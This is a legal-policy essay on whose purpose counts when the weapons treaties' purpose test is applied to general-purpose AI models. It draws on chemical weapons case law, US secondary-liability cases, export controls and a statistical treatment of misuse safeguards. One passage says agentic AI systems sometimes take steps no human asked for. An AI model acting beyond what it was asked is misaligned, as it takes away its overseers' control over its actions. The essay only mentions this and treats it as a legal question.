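# Whose purpose counts when a general-purpose AI model is judged under a purpose test

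## How weapons treaties use purpose, and why general-purpose AI models strain the test

A purpose test is a rule that permits or bans the same object or act depending on what it is for. The best-known examples in international law are in two disarmament treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993. Each treaty covers a very wide class of germs or poisons, rather than a closed list, and exempts whatever its holder keeps for peaceful or other permitted purposes. Diplomats and lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Under this criterion, chlorine counts as a chemical weapon when it is put in an artillery shell but not when a factory uses it as an ordinary commodity.

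General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, can do many different tasks, most of which nobody had specified when the models were trained. The same model can help a student with organic chemistry and a burglar with alarm systems. Anyone who wants to ban some uses of AI without banning AI is therefore in much the same position as the treaty drafters, who wanted to outlaw gas warfare but keep the chemical industry, so a purpose test is an obvious thing to borrow.

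A purpose test only works if there is an intent-holder, meaning a person or body whose purpose decides the matter. For a tank of chlorine, that is usually whoever controls it. For a model, it could be the company that trained it, the company that built a product on it, the person using it, a government or, more awkwardly, the model itself.

### What the two treaties prohibit

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), as reprinted by the US National Academies, each member state undertakes never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two kinds of thing. The first is biological agents and toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means disease-preventing, as with a vaccine. The second is any weapon, equipment or delivery system designed to use such agents or toxins "for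 hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

The formula goes back to 1969, when Britain submitted a draft to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Conference. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, that draft already banned agents in types and quantities without a peaceful justification. The negotiators knew that much life sciences research could lead to a vaccine or to a weapon. The National Academies (2017) explain that the negotiators did not want to settle exactly which experiments the treaty would allow, so the ban starts at development and does not explicitly cover research.

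The CWC reaches a similar result in two steps. Its Article II is on the website of the OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty from The Hague. The first step defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Intentions play no part here, and a great many ordinary substances qualify. The second step makes every toxic chemical a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and even then the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". There are four groups of permitted purposes:

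- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks;
- military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare (a rocket fuel that happens to be poisonous, for instance);
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

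The CWC thus starts from prohibition. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a blog explainer from The Trench on the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, identifies this as the key to the whole definition. The treaty lists four exceptions without defining a "chemical weapons purpose", so any use outside those exceptions is banned, including one that nobody had thought of in 1993.

The two treaties word the test slightly differently. The BWC's wording concerns whether a peaceful purpose could justify holding an agent of that type and in that quantity. The CWC also requires the holder to intend a permitted purpose, and the type and quantity of the chemicals must fit that purpose. A holder therefore fails the CWC test by intending a prohibited use, even with an ordinary stockpile, or by having a stockpile that their permitted purpose doesn't explain.

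### Why purpose and not a list

A list of banned chemicals would have been easier to enforce, but some chemicals are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and hostile applications. *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a 2000 fact sheet from the OPCW, gives chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as examples. All three are key ingredients in numerous commercial products, and armies used all three as weapons in the First World War. German forces released around 160 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres on 22 April 1915, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). Listing chlorine would have outlawed a basic industrial chemical, while omitting it would have left states free to stockpile it for use as a weapon.

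Lists also go out of date, because they can't include compounds that chemists haven't made yet. Sellers (2017), in *When is a Chemical Weapon Not a Chemical Weapon?*, treats the criterion as the treaty's way of covering past, present and future weapons, and cites fentanyl, an opioid that doctors commonly use as an anaesthetic but that can also be used as a weapon.

The three Schedules in the CWC's Annex on Chemicals are lists used to direct reporting and inspection. Schedule 1 holds chemicals that almost by definition have a single purpose, and a state may make them only in small volumes at one facility under strict OPCW supervision. Chlorine is on none of the three lists. Under the Annex, the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The Trench observes that Russia tends to emphasise the Schedules over the general purpose criterion, and that this has influenced its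 position on chlorine.

One clause in the treaty's definition of a production facility comes close to dropping purpose altogether. It covers plants that make an unscheduled chemical that has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the territory concerned, "but can be used for chemical weapons purposes". An inspector can apply this clause without knowing what the plant manager intends to do with the chemical.

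### How type and quantity serve as evidence

Inspectors cannot observe intentions, but they can count drums and look inside shells. The words "types and quantities" let them use those observations as evidence about purpose. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the "Principle of Consistency", which requires a chemical to be of a type and quantity appropriate to the peaceful purpose that the state claims for it.

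Abram Chayes, Matthew Meselson and R. Justin Smith imagined a state with a stockpile of 105mm howitzer shells full of tear gas. Their statement is printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996), the record of hearings held before the United States ratified the treaty. Tear gas is lawful for riot control, so the state might claim to be complying with the treaty. Chayes and his co-authors checked the stockpile against each of the four permitted purposes. Howitzer shells have no industrial or medical use. Protective purposes might conceivably cover a small number of shells, for training troops to operate in contaminated surroundings, but not a stockpile. They could find no other military use that avoided using the gas as a method of warfare, and no police force has a legitimate use for howitzer shells. The stockpile is therefore a chemical weapon,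 and reaching that conclusion requires no direct evidence of the state's intent. Quantity matters separately from type here, because a handful of the same shells might have been permitted.

The same steps apply to chlorine. Suppose a waterworks uses two tonnes a month to disinfect a town's supply and keeps four tonnes on site, in ordinary industrial cylinders connected to dosing equipment. Type and quantity both fit the stated purpose, so the chlorine is not a chemical weapon and the treaty's ban does not apply. Now suppose someone has filled munitions with the chlorine. The substance is chemically identical, but munitions have no use in disinfecting water, so the type does not fit the purpose in any quantity. The munitions themselves are also chemical weapons if someone designed them specifically to cause harm by releasing the gas.

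The cases in between are harder to judge. If the waterworks held 160 tonnes of chlorine, as much as the Germans released at Ypres, it would have more than six years' supply, and an inspector would want an explanation. But if an employee takes two cylinders, intending to open them in a crowded market, the chlorine becomes a chemical weapon without any change in type or quantity that an inspector could have noticed beforehand. The world produces more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year, and The Trench concludes that such volumes make any inspection scheme for it impossible. Inferring purpose from physical facts works well for stockpiles and filled munitions, but it has never been a good way to catch small diversions of common goods.

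### Whose purpose the texts mean

Article II exempts chemicals "where intended" for permitted purposes but does not specify whose intention counts. This hardly matters within the treaty itself. States make the promises in Article I, including one not to assist others in prohibited activities, so the natural reading is that the purpose is that of the state that makes or keeps the chemical.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each member state to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and to pass criminal laws to that effect. The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, notes in its *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* that both the CWC and the BWC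 oblige states to prohibit the banned activities on their territory, but only the CWC expressly requires penal legislation.

When a national parliament writes the purpose test into criminal law, courts apply a test designed for governments to individuals. Under the British Chemical Weapons Act 1996, as Sellers sets out, whether an object counts as a chemical weapon depends on the purpose of the person accused of possessing it. Judges then have to decide what "peaceful" means for an individual. In 2015 British prosecutors charged a sixteen-year-old with trying to buy 10 milligrams of abrin, a plant toxin, on the dark web. His lawyers argued that he had wanted it for suicide, which they said was technically a peaceful purpose. The judge answered that suicide is by definition an act of violence. The Trench's *On suicide, riot control and ‘other peaceful purposes’ under the BTWC* disputes this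 reading, arguing that the treaty's negotiators meant peaceful as opposed to warlike, and warns that national courts may come to interpret differently terms that are supposed to mean the same for all members.

The fullest judicial treatment of the question is the US Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Bond v. United States*. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and ordered potassium dichromate, a photo-printing chemical, on Amazon. Between November 2006 and June 2007, she spread the chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and door knob on at least 24 occasions. Both substances can kill in high enough doses, but nobody disputed that Bond wanted only to give Haynes an uncomfortable rash. Haynes's only injury was a thumb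 burn, which she rinsed with water.

Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229 of the statute that implements the CWC. Following the treaty's definition closely, they reasoned that the chemicals were toxic and an assault is not a peaceful purpose, so Bond had knowingly used a chemical weapon. Bond replied that "peaceful" should mean "not warlike", and that her conduct, however bad, was not an act of war. The federal appeals court rejected that argument.

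All nine justices voted to reverse, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*, but for different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, relied on the constitutional principle that local crime belongs mainly to the states, so the Court will not read a federal statute as taking it over unless Congress has clearly indicated as much. He did not find that Bond had a permitted purpose. The breadth of the statute's definition made him doubt that Congress had given a clear indication. On the government's reading, he wrote, a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. He therefore used the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", which in his view depends on the particular chemicals and the circumstances of their use. The same compounds might count if someone poisoned a city's water supply with them.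 He doubted that the treaty had anything to do with Bond's conduct but declined to interpret its scope.

Justice Scalia, with Justices Thomas and Alito agreeing on this point, thought the statute was clear. Bond had toxic chemicals and did not have them for a peaceful purpose: "Ergo, Bond violated the Act." He would still have ruled for her, because he thought the statute was unconstitutional as applied to her. He complained that the majority's reading left people unable to tell in advance what was a crime. Keeping detergent under the sink seemed to be safe, for example, but he asked what would happen if someone tipped it into a neighbourhood water fountain.

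Scalia's reading of the definition is the more natural one, and it shows how the test works on a single person. The online seller's purpose was innocent, and so, as far as anyone knows, was the employer's. Neither fact helps Bond on Scalia's reading, because only the purpose of the person who holds and uses the chemical counts. The majority opinion is evidence that a purpose test covering an almost unlimited class of objects becomes uncomfortable when it reaches private life. The Court made the test manageable by bringing back physical facts about what sort of chemical it was and how much harm it could do in the setting.

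### Purpose, knowledge, foreseeability and capability

Bond wanted to cause a rash, but the chemicals she used could kill. Her intent and the chemicals' lethality bear on different legal standards, which are easy to confuse. There are four such standards, and chlorine can illustrate each one.

A man who buys chlorine in order to gas his neighbour acts with purpose, because he wants the harm. A dealer who hears the plan and sells him the cylinder anyway, only for the money, has knowledge without purpose, because he knows the customer's aim but does not share it. A second dealer hears no plan, but her customer has no swimming pool, pays in cash and asks how far the gas drifts in a light wind. A court could judge her by foreseeability, an objective standard based on what a reasonable dealer would have expected, whatever she actually thought. Much of the law on suppliers concerns whether knowledge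 or foreseeability should apply to them. A town that forbids anyone to keep more than fifty kilograms of any gas that kills at low concentrations is using a capability test. The manager of the public baths and the poisoner both break the rule if they exceed the limit, whatever their motives.

Each step along that sequence makes the rule easier to apply but also makes it cover more innocent people. The CWC mixes these approaches. It defines toxic chemicals by what they can do and exempts them by purpose, but their types and quantities must fit that purpose, so someone who has only physical facts can check the claim.

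### Five candidates and one set of weights

Two student competition papers disagree on whether AI weakens the BWC's purpose test. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) argues that the treaty covers pathogens designed by AI just as it covers those made with older methods, because the test is the purpose for which people use a technology. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) accepts that the broad definition is the treaty's strength but argues that new technology, including large language models, is outpacing it and opening an "accountability vacuum". The first paper seems right about the pathogen, since a state that keeps one for hostile ends is in breach, whoever or whatever proposed its sequence. But there is no settled answer to whose purpose counts when judging the model that proposed it.

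When a drug company offers its staff a chemistry assistant, there are five candidates for whose purpose counts. The developer, the organisation that trained the underlying model, wanted to sell something that does almost everything. (EU law calls the use that such a company states in its documents the "intended purpose".) The deployer, which puts the system to use under its own authority, is the drug company, and it wants new medicines. The user is the chemist, who may want a medicine or a nerve agent. The state owes the treaty duties whatever the other parties do, and it may also be a customer with plans of its own. The fifth candidate is the model itself. Some AI systems now carry out long chains of actions with little supervision, and they sometimes take steps that no human asked for. People disagree about whether such behaviour amounts to a purpose in any sense the law should recognise,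 but if nobody else intended the result, the law must either look for a purpose in the model or find none.

A chemical can also pass through several hands, and the purpose that counts in law is that of whoever holds it at the time. This works because a cylinder of the chemical is in one place and gets used up. Model weights, the numbers produced by training and used to run the model, can be in many places and are not used up. One set of weights serves every purpose at once, so neither its type nor its quantity is evidence of a particular purpose.

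With chlorine, type distinguished a cylinder at a dosing pump from a filled shell. A drug company's medicinal chemist and a would-be poisoner use the same model file, and an inspector could examine it for a year without learning which of them it was for. The inspector could perhaps establish what the model can do, but a purpose test was meant to look beyond capability. Quantity doesn't reveal a model's purpose either. An inspector can judge whether four tonnes of chlorine is a reasonable amount because a town needs a certain amount of clean water, but peaceful use of a model doesn't require any particular number of copies. A single copy can serve millions of people, extra copies cost almost nothing, and a thousand of them suggest only that demand is high.

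The treaties' other provisions do not fill the gap. A model is neither a germ nor a toxic chemical, and the closest category in either treaty is equipment, which must be designed for hostile use. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports the American view that the BWC bans items whose design indicates either that they could have no other use or that they were intended to be capable of hostile use. The ICRC remarks that few items would meet these criteria. A general-purpose model has many other uses. The CWC's clause on production plants is a poor fit for the same reason, since it depends on the absence of a lawful need.

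Some models are less general. If someone trains a general model further on nothing but data about nerve agents, the result is more like the howitzer shell, and an inspector can learn something from its type. But this only helps with people who build a special tool, because a user who can get what he wants by typing a request to the ordinary model leaves its weights unchanged.

So the evidence of purpose has to come from outside the weights. It includes the instructions users type, records of what a system then did, contracts, sales material, and the developer's safeguards, which are the technical and organisational measures meant to stop or detect a banned use. This is good evidence, and courts handle similar material every day. But a contract is evidence about a developer and its customer, while a typed request is evidence about a user. The rule therefore has to specify whose purpose it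 is about before an investigator can decide which evidence to examine.

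## Suppliers who know what their customers may do

Courts and regulators have long dealt with suppliers whose products have many uses, some of them criminal. A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model is in a similar position, and the legal issue is whether the buyer's purpose counts as the supplier's. War crimes law, American law on multi-use technology and export controls give different answers. A supplier who knows what a particular customer intends can receive a long prison sentence, but in the American cases, suppliers who knew only that some unidentified people among millions would misuse a service did not even have to pay damages.

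### What Frans van Anraat knew

Frans van Anraat was a Dutch businessman who sold thiodiglycol to Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but a single reaction turns it into mustard gas. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he bought more than 1,100 tonnes in the United States and Japan and supplied it through companies in several countries. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians in the 1980–88 war, and against its own Kurdish population.

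In December 2005 the District Court of The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes, acquitted him of complicity in genocide and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Court of Appeal reached the same verdicts in May 2007 but raised the sentence to 17 years. In June 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction but cut the sentence by six months because the proceedings had lasted so long.

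According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, the Court of Appeal reasoned that van Anraat knew his thiodiglycol was going into mustard gas and that Iraq was fighting a long war, so he was aware that Iraq would use the gas "in the ordinary course of events". He also knew that Iraq had already used it.

The evidence included the size of the orders. Disarmament Insight's *War crimes* (2009) reports that the court considered that Iraq could have used so much thiodiglycol only for military purposes. Weapons inspectors also reason from types and quantities, but they infer the holder's purpose, while the Dutch judges inferred what the seller knew.

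JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) reports a further ground for the Supreme Court's ruling, that van Anraat remained Iraq's only supplier after the gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. This fits poorly with the appeal court's findings, repeated in The Hague District Court's *Judgment under Article 36e SR (Dutch Criminal Code)* (2011), which date the proven deliveries between mid-1985 and February 1988, before the attack on 16 March 1988. His awareness of earlier attacks is a firmer ground for the conviction.

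He did not need to know where or when the bombs would fall, and the judges did not need to trace a particular delivery to a particular bomb. The Court of Appeal found that he had supplied at least 38% of Iraq's thiodiglycol from 1980 to 1988. Other suppliers had stopped during 1984, and from 1985 the regime depended on him completely, which was enough to make him an accessory to the attacks of 1987 and 1988.

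When prosecutors later tried to recover van Anraat's profits, the law did require them to link deliveries to attacks. The District Court confined the claim to thiodiglycol that had ended up in the munitions Iraq used in nine proven attacks. The judges counted aircraft from witness statements and assumed that each carried two mustard gas bombs. The prosecution had asked for almost €1.09 million, but according to the International Crimes Database, van Anraat had to pay €3,493. A court may be able to link only a small part of a supplier's business to specific harms, even when his overall contribution is beyond doubt.

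The presiding trial judge, Roel van Rossum, expressly rejected the argument that Iraq would have found another source of the chemicals, according to Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*. Sluiter and Yau (2019) explain in *Aiding and abetting and causation in the commission of international crimes* that under Dutch law an accomplice's help must have had a certain effect on the crime but need not have been indispensable.

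They also describe a philosophical dispute behind that rule. John Gardner argued that an accomplice must make a difference to how much wrongdoing occurs. Christopher Kutz replied with the example of a guard who deliberately fails to sound the alarm during a burglary, and who seems complicit whether or not he caused anything. The dispute matters for AI developers because they can often say that a user would have got the same answer from a competitor. That might be a defence on Gardner's view, but it would be a weak one in a Dutch court.

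### The same chemical and two different charges

The District Court accepted that the Iraqi campaign against the Kurds was genocidal, but it acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide. According to the International Crimes Database's summary of the judgment, an accomplice must know that the main perpetrator intends to destroy the group. The evidence did not show that van Anraat knew of this intent when he delivered the chemicals.

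The Court of Appeal reached the same verdict on different grounds. Dutch law has a less demanding standard, usually called conditional intent, under which an accomplice need only knowingly accept a reasonable chance that a result will follow. The judges declined to decide whether conditional intent was enough for genocide, because the evidence did not meet even that standard. The abstract of *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* calls the difference between the two courts' grounds significant.

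So the same deliveries made van Anraat an accomplice to one crime and not to another. He knew what Iraq would do with the gas, but the prosecution could not show that he knew of a plan to destroy a people. A supplier's knowledge has to match the particular crime. This is awkward for anyone judging an AI developer, because a request can show what a user wants to make without showing why.

Dutch courts have since applied conditional intent to another businessman, Guus Kouwenhoven, who supplied weapons during the conflict in Liberia. According to *The “Kouwenhoven” Case* (2021), the test was whether he had consciously accepted the probability that war crimes would accompany his support. This test is closer to foreseeability, but it still depends on what he accepted, and his customer was a government whose conduct he could observe.

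Knowledge also mattered in a civil case. Van Campenhout reported for Reuters on a claim by Iranian victims of mustard gas against two Dutch companies that had supplied raw materials. The court held Forafina liable after it did not appear to defend itself, so that ruling is little guide to the standard. The court cleared Otjiha, accepting that the company had not known what Saddam Hussein's government would do with the material. This suggests that selling a dangerous chemical to Iraq in wartime was not enough for liability without knowledge of its use.

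Van Anraat's reasons for selling hardly mattered to his guilt. The Court of Appeal assumed that he had acted exclusively for profit. It could exceed the 15 years that prosecutors had requested because his repeated offences raised the maximum to 20. The judges also warned anyone who trades in weapons or their raw materials to exercise "increased vigilance" or risk the same fate. At first, Van Anraat had little warning from export law, because the Netherlands did not require a special licence for thiodiglycol until early 1985, as Disarmament Insight points out, and the Chemical Weapons Convention did not yet exist.

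### Whether an accomplice must share the purpose

The Dutch judges applied Dutch criminal law. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), appears to require more. Under Article 25(3)(c), a person who helps with a crime, including by supplying the means, is guilty of assisting it if he does so "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime".

Earlier international courts had mostly asked what the accused knew. Plomp (2014), in *Aiding and Abetting*, discusses the trials after the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal held that businessmen who cooperated with Hitler were not innocent "if they knew what they were doing". A British military court tried three men from the firm that supplied Zyklon B, a pesticide that the SS used to murder people in concentration camps. They were charged with supplying the gas while knowing of that use.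 The court sentenced the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his colleague Karl Weinbacher to death and acquitted the third man.

A lack of knowledge could also lead to acquittal. Four managers of the chemical conglomerate IG Farben had taken part in German rearmament. An American tribunal acquitted them of crimes against peace because they were not military experts and so could not have known that they were helping to prepare an aggressive war.

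A blog post by Rethinking SLIC, a Dutch research project on liability for assisting international crimes, reviews the case law on whether knowledge is still enough at the ICC. In the *Mbarushimana* case, the judges held that under this article "knowledge is not enough for responsibility". Most later chambers followed them or saw no need to comment. One trial chamber, in *Bemba and others*, read the article differently. It said that the accomplice's purpose must relate to his own act of assistance, but that he need only know that the crime will occur in the ordinary course of events.

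Van Anraat's guilt at the ICC could have depended on which meaning of "purpose" the court applied. Under the ordinary meaning, prosecutors would have had to prove that he wanted to make gas attacks easier, and a finding that he cared only about money would have been a serious obstacle. On the *Bemba* reading, he would be guilty because he meant to supply thiodiglycol and knew what would follow. One could also argue that his greed gave him a reason to want the attacks, since Iraq needed to buy more thiodiglycol as it used up its gas. But the prosecution would still have to prove that he saw it that way.

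Scholars disagree about which reading is right. Van Sliedregt and Popova ask whether the helper needs a "volitional commitment to the criminal outcome" or something less. Rethinking SLIC quotes their warning that the purpose requirement cannot be "interpreted away, into non-existence", and argues that the *Bemba* chamber did so. An arms executive always intends weapons to be useful to the customer, so requiring purpose only for the act of helping excludes almost nobody. The same is true of an AI company, which trains its models to be helpful to everyone. The objection seems right as a reading of the text, and no appeals chamber has reviewed the *Bemba* interpretation.

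The choice between purpose and knowledge may matter less in practice than the argument suggests. Article 25(3)(d) separately covers people who contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, and it requires only knowledge that the group intends to commit the crime. Rethinking SLIC expects prosecutors to prefer this route. A government making mustard gas is such a group. The choice would matter more for an AI developer whose customer acts alone, because a lone chatbot user is not a group.

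All these cases concern suppliers who dealt with an identifiable buyer. The most common situation is called neutral business assistance. *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law* (Hajdin, 2023) gives the example of a company that legally sells generic goods, such as computer technology, at market rates. The company has no criminal purpose, but the sale makes the buyer more able to violate human rights. American courts have had to decide how to treat such a company when it has millions of buyers.

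### From video recorders to internet access

The American answer began with *Sony v. Universal* (1984). Film studios sued Sony, the maker of the Betamax home video recorder, because some owners used it to copy films and programmes unlawfully. The US Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that a company selling copying equipment does not contribute to its customers' infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. Sony surely knew that some buyers would break the law, but it had no continuing contact with them and could not tell which ones would.

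*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned companies that distributed free file-sharing software, which people used overwhelmingly to copy music and films without permission. The Court held that anyone who distributes a product with the object of promoting infringement is liable for users' resulting infringement. As evidence of the companies' own aims, it cited their efforts to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service that lawsuits had closed, and their advertising income, which grew as people used the software more. The Court also treated their failure to filter out infringing files as evidence of purpose, but said that a missing safeguard would not have been enough without other evidence.

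*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) involved much graver harm. An Islamic State gunman had killed a man in an Istanbul nightclub, and the victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute covering anyone who aids an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The companies knew that the Islamic State was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and the family said they had done too little to remove the group. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The group had used services open to everybody, its dealings with the companies were at arm's length, and the family had not connected the companies to the attack itself.

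The *Taamneh* opinion suggested that a supplier might still be liable for serving a terrorist group in an unusual way or selling it especially dangerous goods. It cited a 1943 case about a drug company that mailed morphine to a doctor in quantities far beyond any normal practice. Van Anraat's shipments would fit that description well. It is unclear whether detailed help with a nerve agent would count as dangerous goods or as a routine service, and the answer could depend on what the model added to material already in a library.

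*Cox v. Sony*, which the Court decided on 25 March 2026, concerned a company that had also received repeated warnings. Cox Communications, which provides internet access to millions of American homes, received more than 163,000 notices of infringement over two years, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026). The notices linked alleged copying to subscribers' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Cox had a policy against infringement and issued warnings and suspensions, which the music companies thought inadequate, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion in 2019, Stohr reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. An appeals court threw out that sum but upheld the finding of contributory infringement.

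The Supreme Court reversed that finding. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the opinion's holding that a provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A plaintiff can prove this intent in two ways, by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or that it offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one without substantial lawful uses.

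Knowledge alone therefore does not make a supplier liable. Justice Thomas, quoted by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, wrote that a company is not liable for merely providing a service to the general public "with knowledge that it will be ...". Continuing to serve customers after learning that they infringe does not make a company liable either. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Resets Meaning of Contributory Liability in Copyright Cases* explains that the appeals court had treated this as a third route to liability, but the justices refused to recognise it.

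All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but only seven joined Thomas's opinion. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have kept other forms of secondary liability available, according to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's summary, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

If the *Cox* rule governed weapons help from AI, a developer would almost always escape liability, because a general-purpose model has many lawful uses and no sensible company would advertise it for poisoning people. The developer could even keep an account open after several warnings about its owner. But there are good reasons not to extend the case that far. Crouch (2026) notes in *Knowledge Isn't Enough* that the copyright statute, unlike patent law, has no specific provision on contributory infringement, so the Court was working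 from its own precedents. Congress has written different rules for graver harms. A federal criminal statute on material support for terrorism covers anyone who provides a service "knowing or intending" that it will be used in certain crimes, including offences involving chemical and biological weapons. Under that wording, a developer who knows that a particular customer is preparing such a crime cannot defend itself by saying it wanted only the subscription fee.

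### Export rules and the duty to notice

Export controls apply before any harm has happened, when an exporter decides whether to ship. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* describes the usual system, in which governments maintain lists of dual-use goods and exporters need a licence to send them abroad. End-use rules, sometimes called catch-all controls, can also require a licence for an ordinary item because of what the buyer will do with it.

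Under the US Export Administration Regulations, such a rule applies to an exporter who knows, or has reason to know, that the item is for a banned end use, such as making chemical weapons. It also applies if the Commerce Department informs the exporter that a licence is necessary.

Under the regulations, knowledge includes both positive knowledge that something is so and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. The Commerce Department publishes a list of warning signs, such as a customer who is reluctant to discuss the end use or a product that does not suit the buyer's line of business. An exporter who sees one is supposed to make inquiries before shipping. So the gas dealer whose customer pays in cash and asks about wind drift would have to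 ask why before selling, even if nobody could prove that she knew his plan.

The power to inform lets the government supply the missing knowledge itself. In August 2022 it sent the chip maker Nvidia a letter requiring the company to get licences to sell its most advanced AI processors to China and Russia, because of the risk that military users there would obtain them. The requirement applied whether or not Nvidia knew which customers had military plans, and it did not depend on proof about any particular sale.

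In May 2025 the Commerce Department issued a policy statement explaining how the end-use rules could apply to chips for training AI models. The statement covered parties headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. A company might need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data-centre operator if it knew that the operator would use them to train a model for such a party, and that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement also warned Americans who support such training in other ways. It added no item to the control list, and its legal force came from existing end-use rules.

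Under this purpose test, a chip seller must judge the purpose of a user several steps down the supply chain. The seller deals with a data centre, which serves a company that trains a model, which a military agency may later use. The agency's purpose decides whether the use is banned, but the seller breaks the rule only if he knows about it. If the model can both write marketing copy and sort intercepted messages, the agency may not have decided how to use it when the seller ships the chips.

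On the same day, the department announced that it would rescind a January 2025 rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, based on the amount of computation used to train them. An exporter could have applied that rule by calculating the amount, without considering the customer. The rule was close to a capability test because it used computation as a proxy for capability.

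Export law also has difficulty with models that anyone can download. The Centre for Future Generations points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on dual-use exports, and the corresponding EU regulation both exclude software that is "generally available to the public". So a chip seller may have to ask about a buyer's weapons plans, while a developer who posts a capable model on a public website does not.

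### A billion users and about a hundred of them

Suppose a developer's model has a billion users, and one in ten million will seek help with a chemical or biological weapon. On these invented figures, the developer can expect about 100 people to try. If users act independently, the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130, and the chance that nobody tries is effectively zero.

The developer therefore knows that some of its users want a weapon, about as surely as van Anraat knew what Iraq wanted. But the chance that any given user is harmless is 9,999,999 in ten million. Knowing how many users have a bad aim is statistical knowledge, while knowing what a particular user is planning is specific knowledge. Van Anraat had specific knowledge of his customer, though not of each victim.

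If statistical knowledge were enough for complicity, the developer would be an accomplice, from the day it opened its service, to any weapon that resulted. Safeguards would reduce the danger, but the developer might still know that someone was likely to get past them. The table below assumes that 100 people try once each and that the chance of stopping one attempt doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

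| Share of attempts that the safeguards stop | Expected number who get through | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Practically certain |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | About 1% |

A developer that stopped 99% of attempts would do a great deal of good but still expect one success. The rule would also penalize a big company for its size, though its users were no more dangerous and its safeguards might well be better. A thousand small companies with a million users each would together expect a hundred attempts, but each would expect only a tenth of one, so none could say it knew of any would-be poisoner among its customers.

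The same reasoning would also apply to search engines, telephone companies and publishers of chemistry textbooks. Such a rule would depend on whether the product could help and how many people had it, regardless of anyone's purpose, so it would be a test of capability and number of users. Some people may want that for the most dangerous capabilities, but they should argue for it openly instead of stretching the meaning of "know".

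Counting only specific knowledge creates the opposite problem. A developer that keeps no records and reads no warnings knows nothing about any individual, so all hundred can use its model without making it an accomplice. A competitor that monitors its service will find some of them and thereby acquire legal duties. The rule about deliberately avoiding facts only partly helps, because it works best when a company had a particular suspicion and chose not to check it, and a company that never looked may never have had one.

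Monitoring does not produce certainty either. If 100 of a billion users were seeking weapons help, an automatic filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one innocent user in 10,000 would flag 90 real cases and about 100,000 chemistry students, novelists and other harmless people. A flagged user would have roughly a one in 1,100 chance of being a real case. That is far higher than the one in ten million chance for users overall, but far too low to count as knowledge that this person is building a weapon.

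If human reviewers then correctly confirmed 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 of the harmless ones, they would end up with 81 real cases and about 100 mistaken ones. Each person on that list would have about a 45% chance of being dangerous, which begins to resemble the "high probability" in the export regulations. At ten minutes per flagged account, the review would take some 17,000 hours, or about nine people working for a year, which is a small expense for a company with a billion users.

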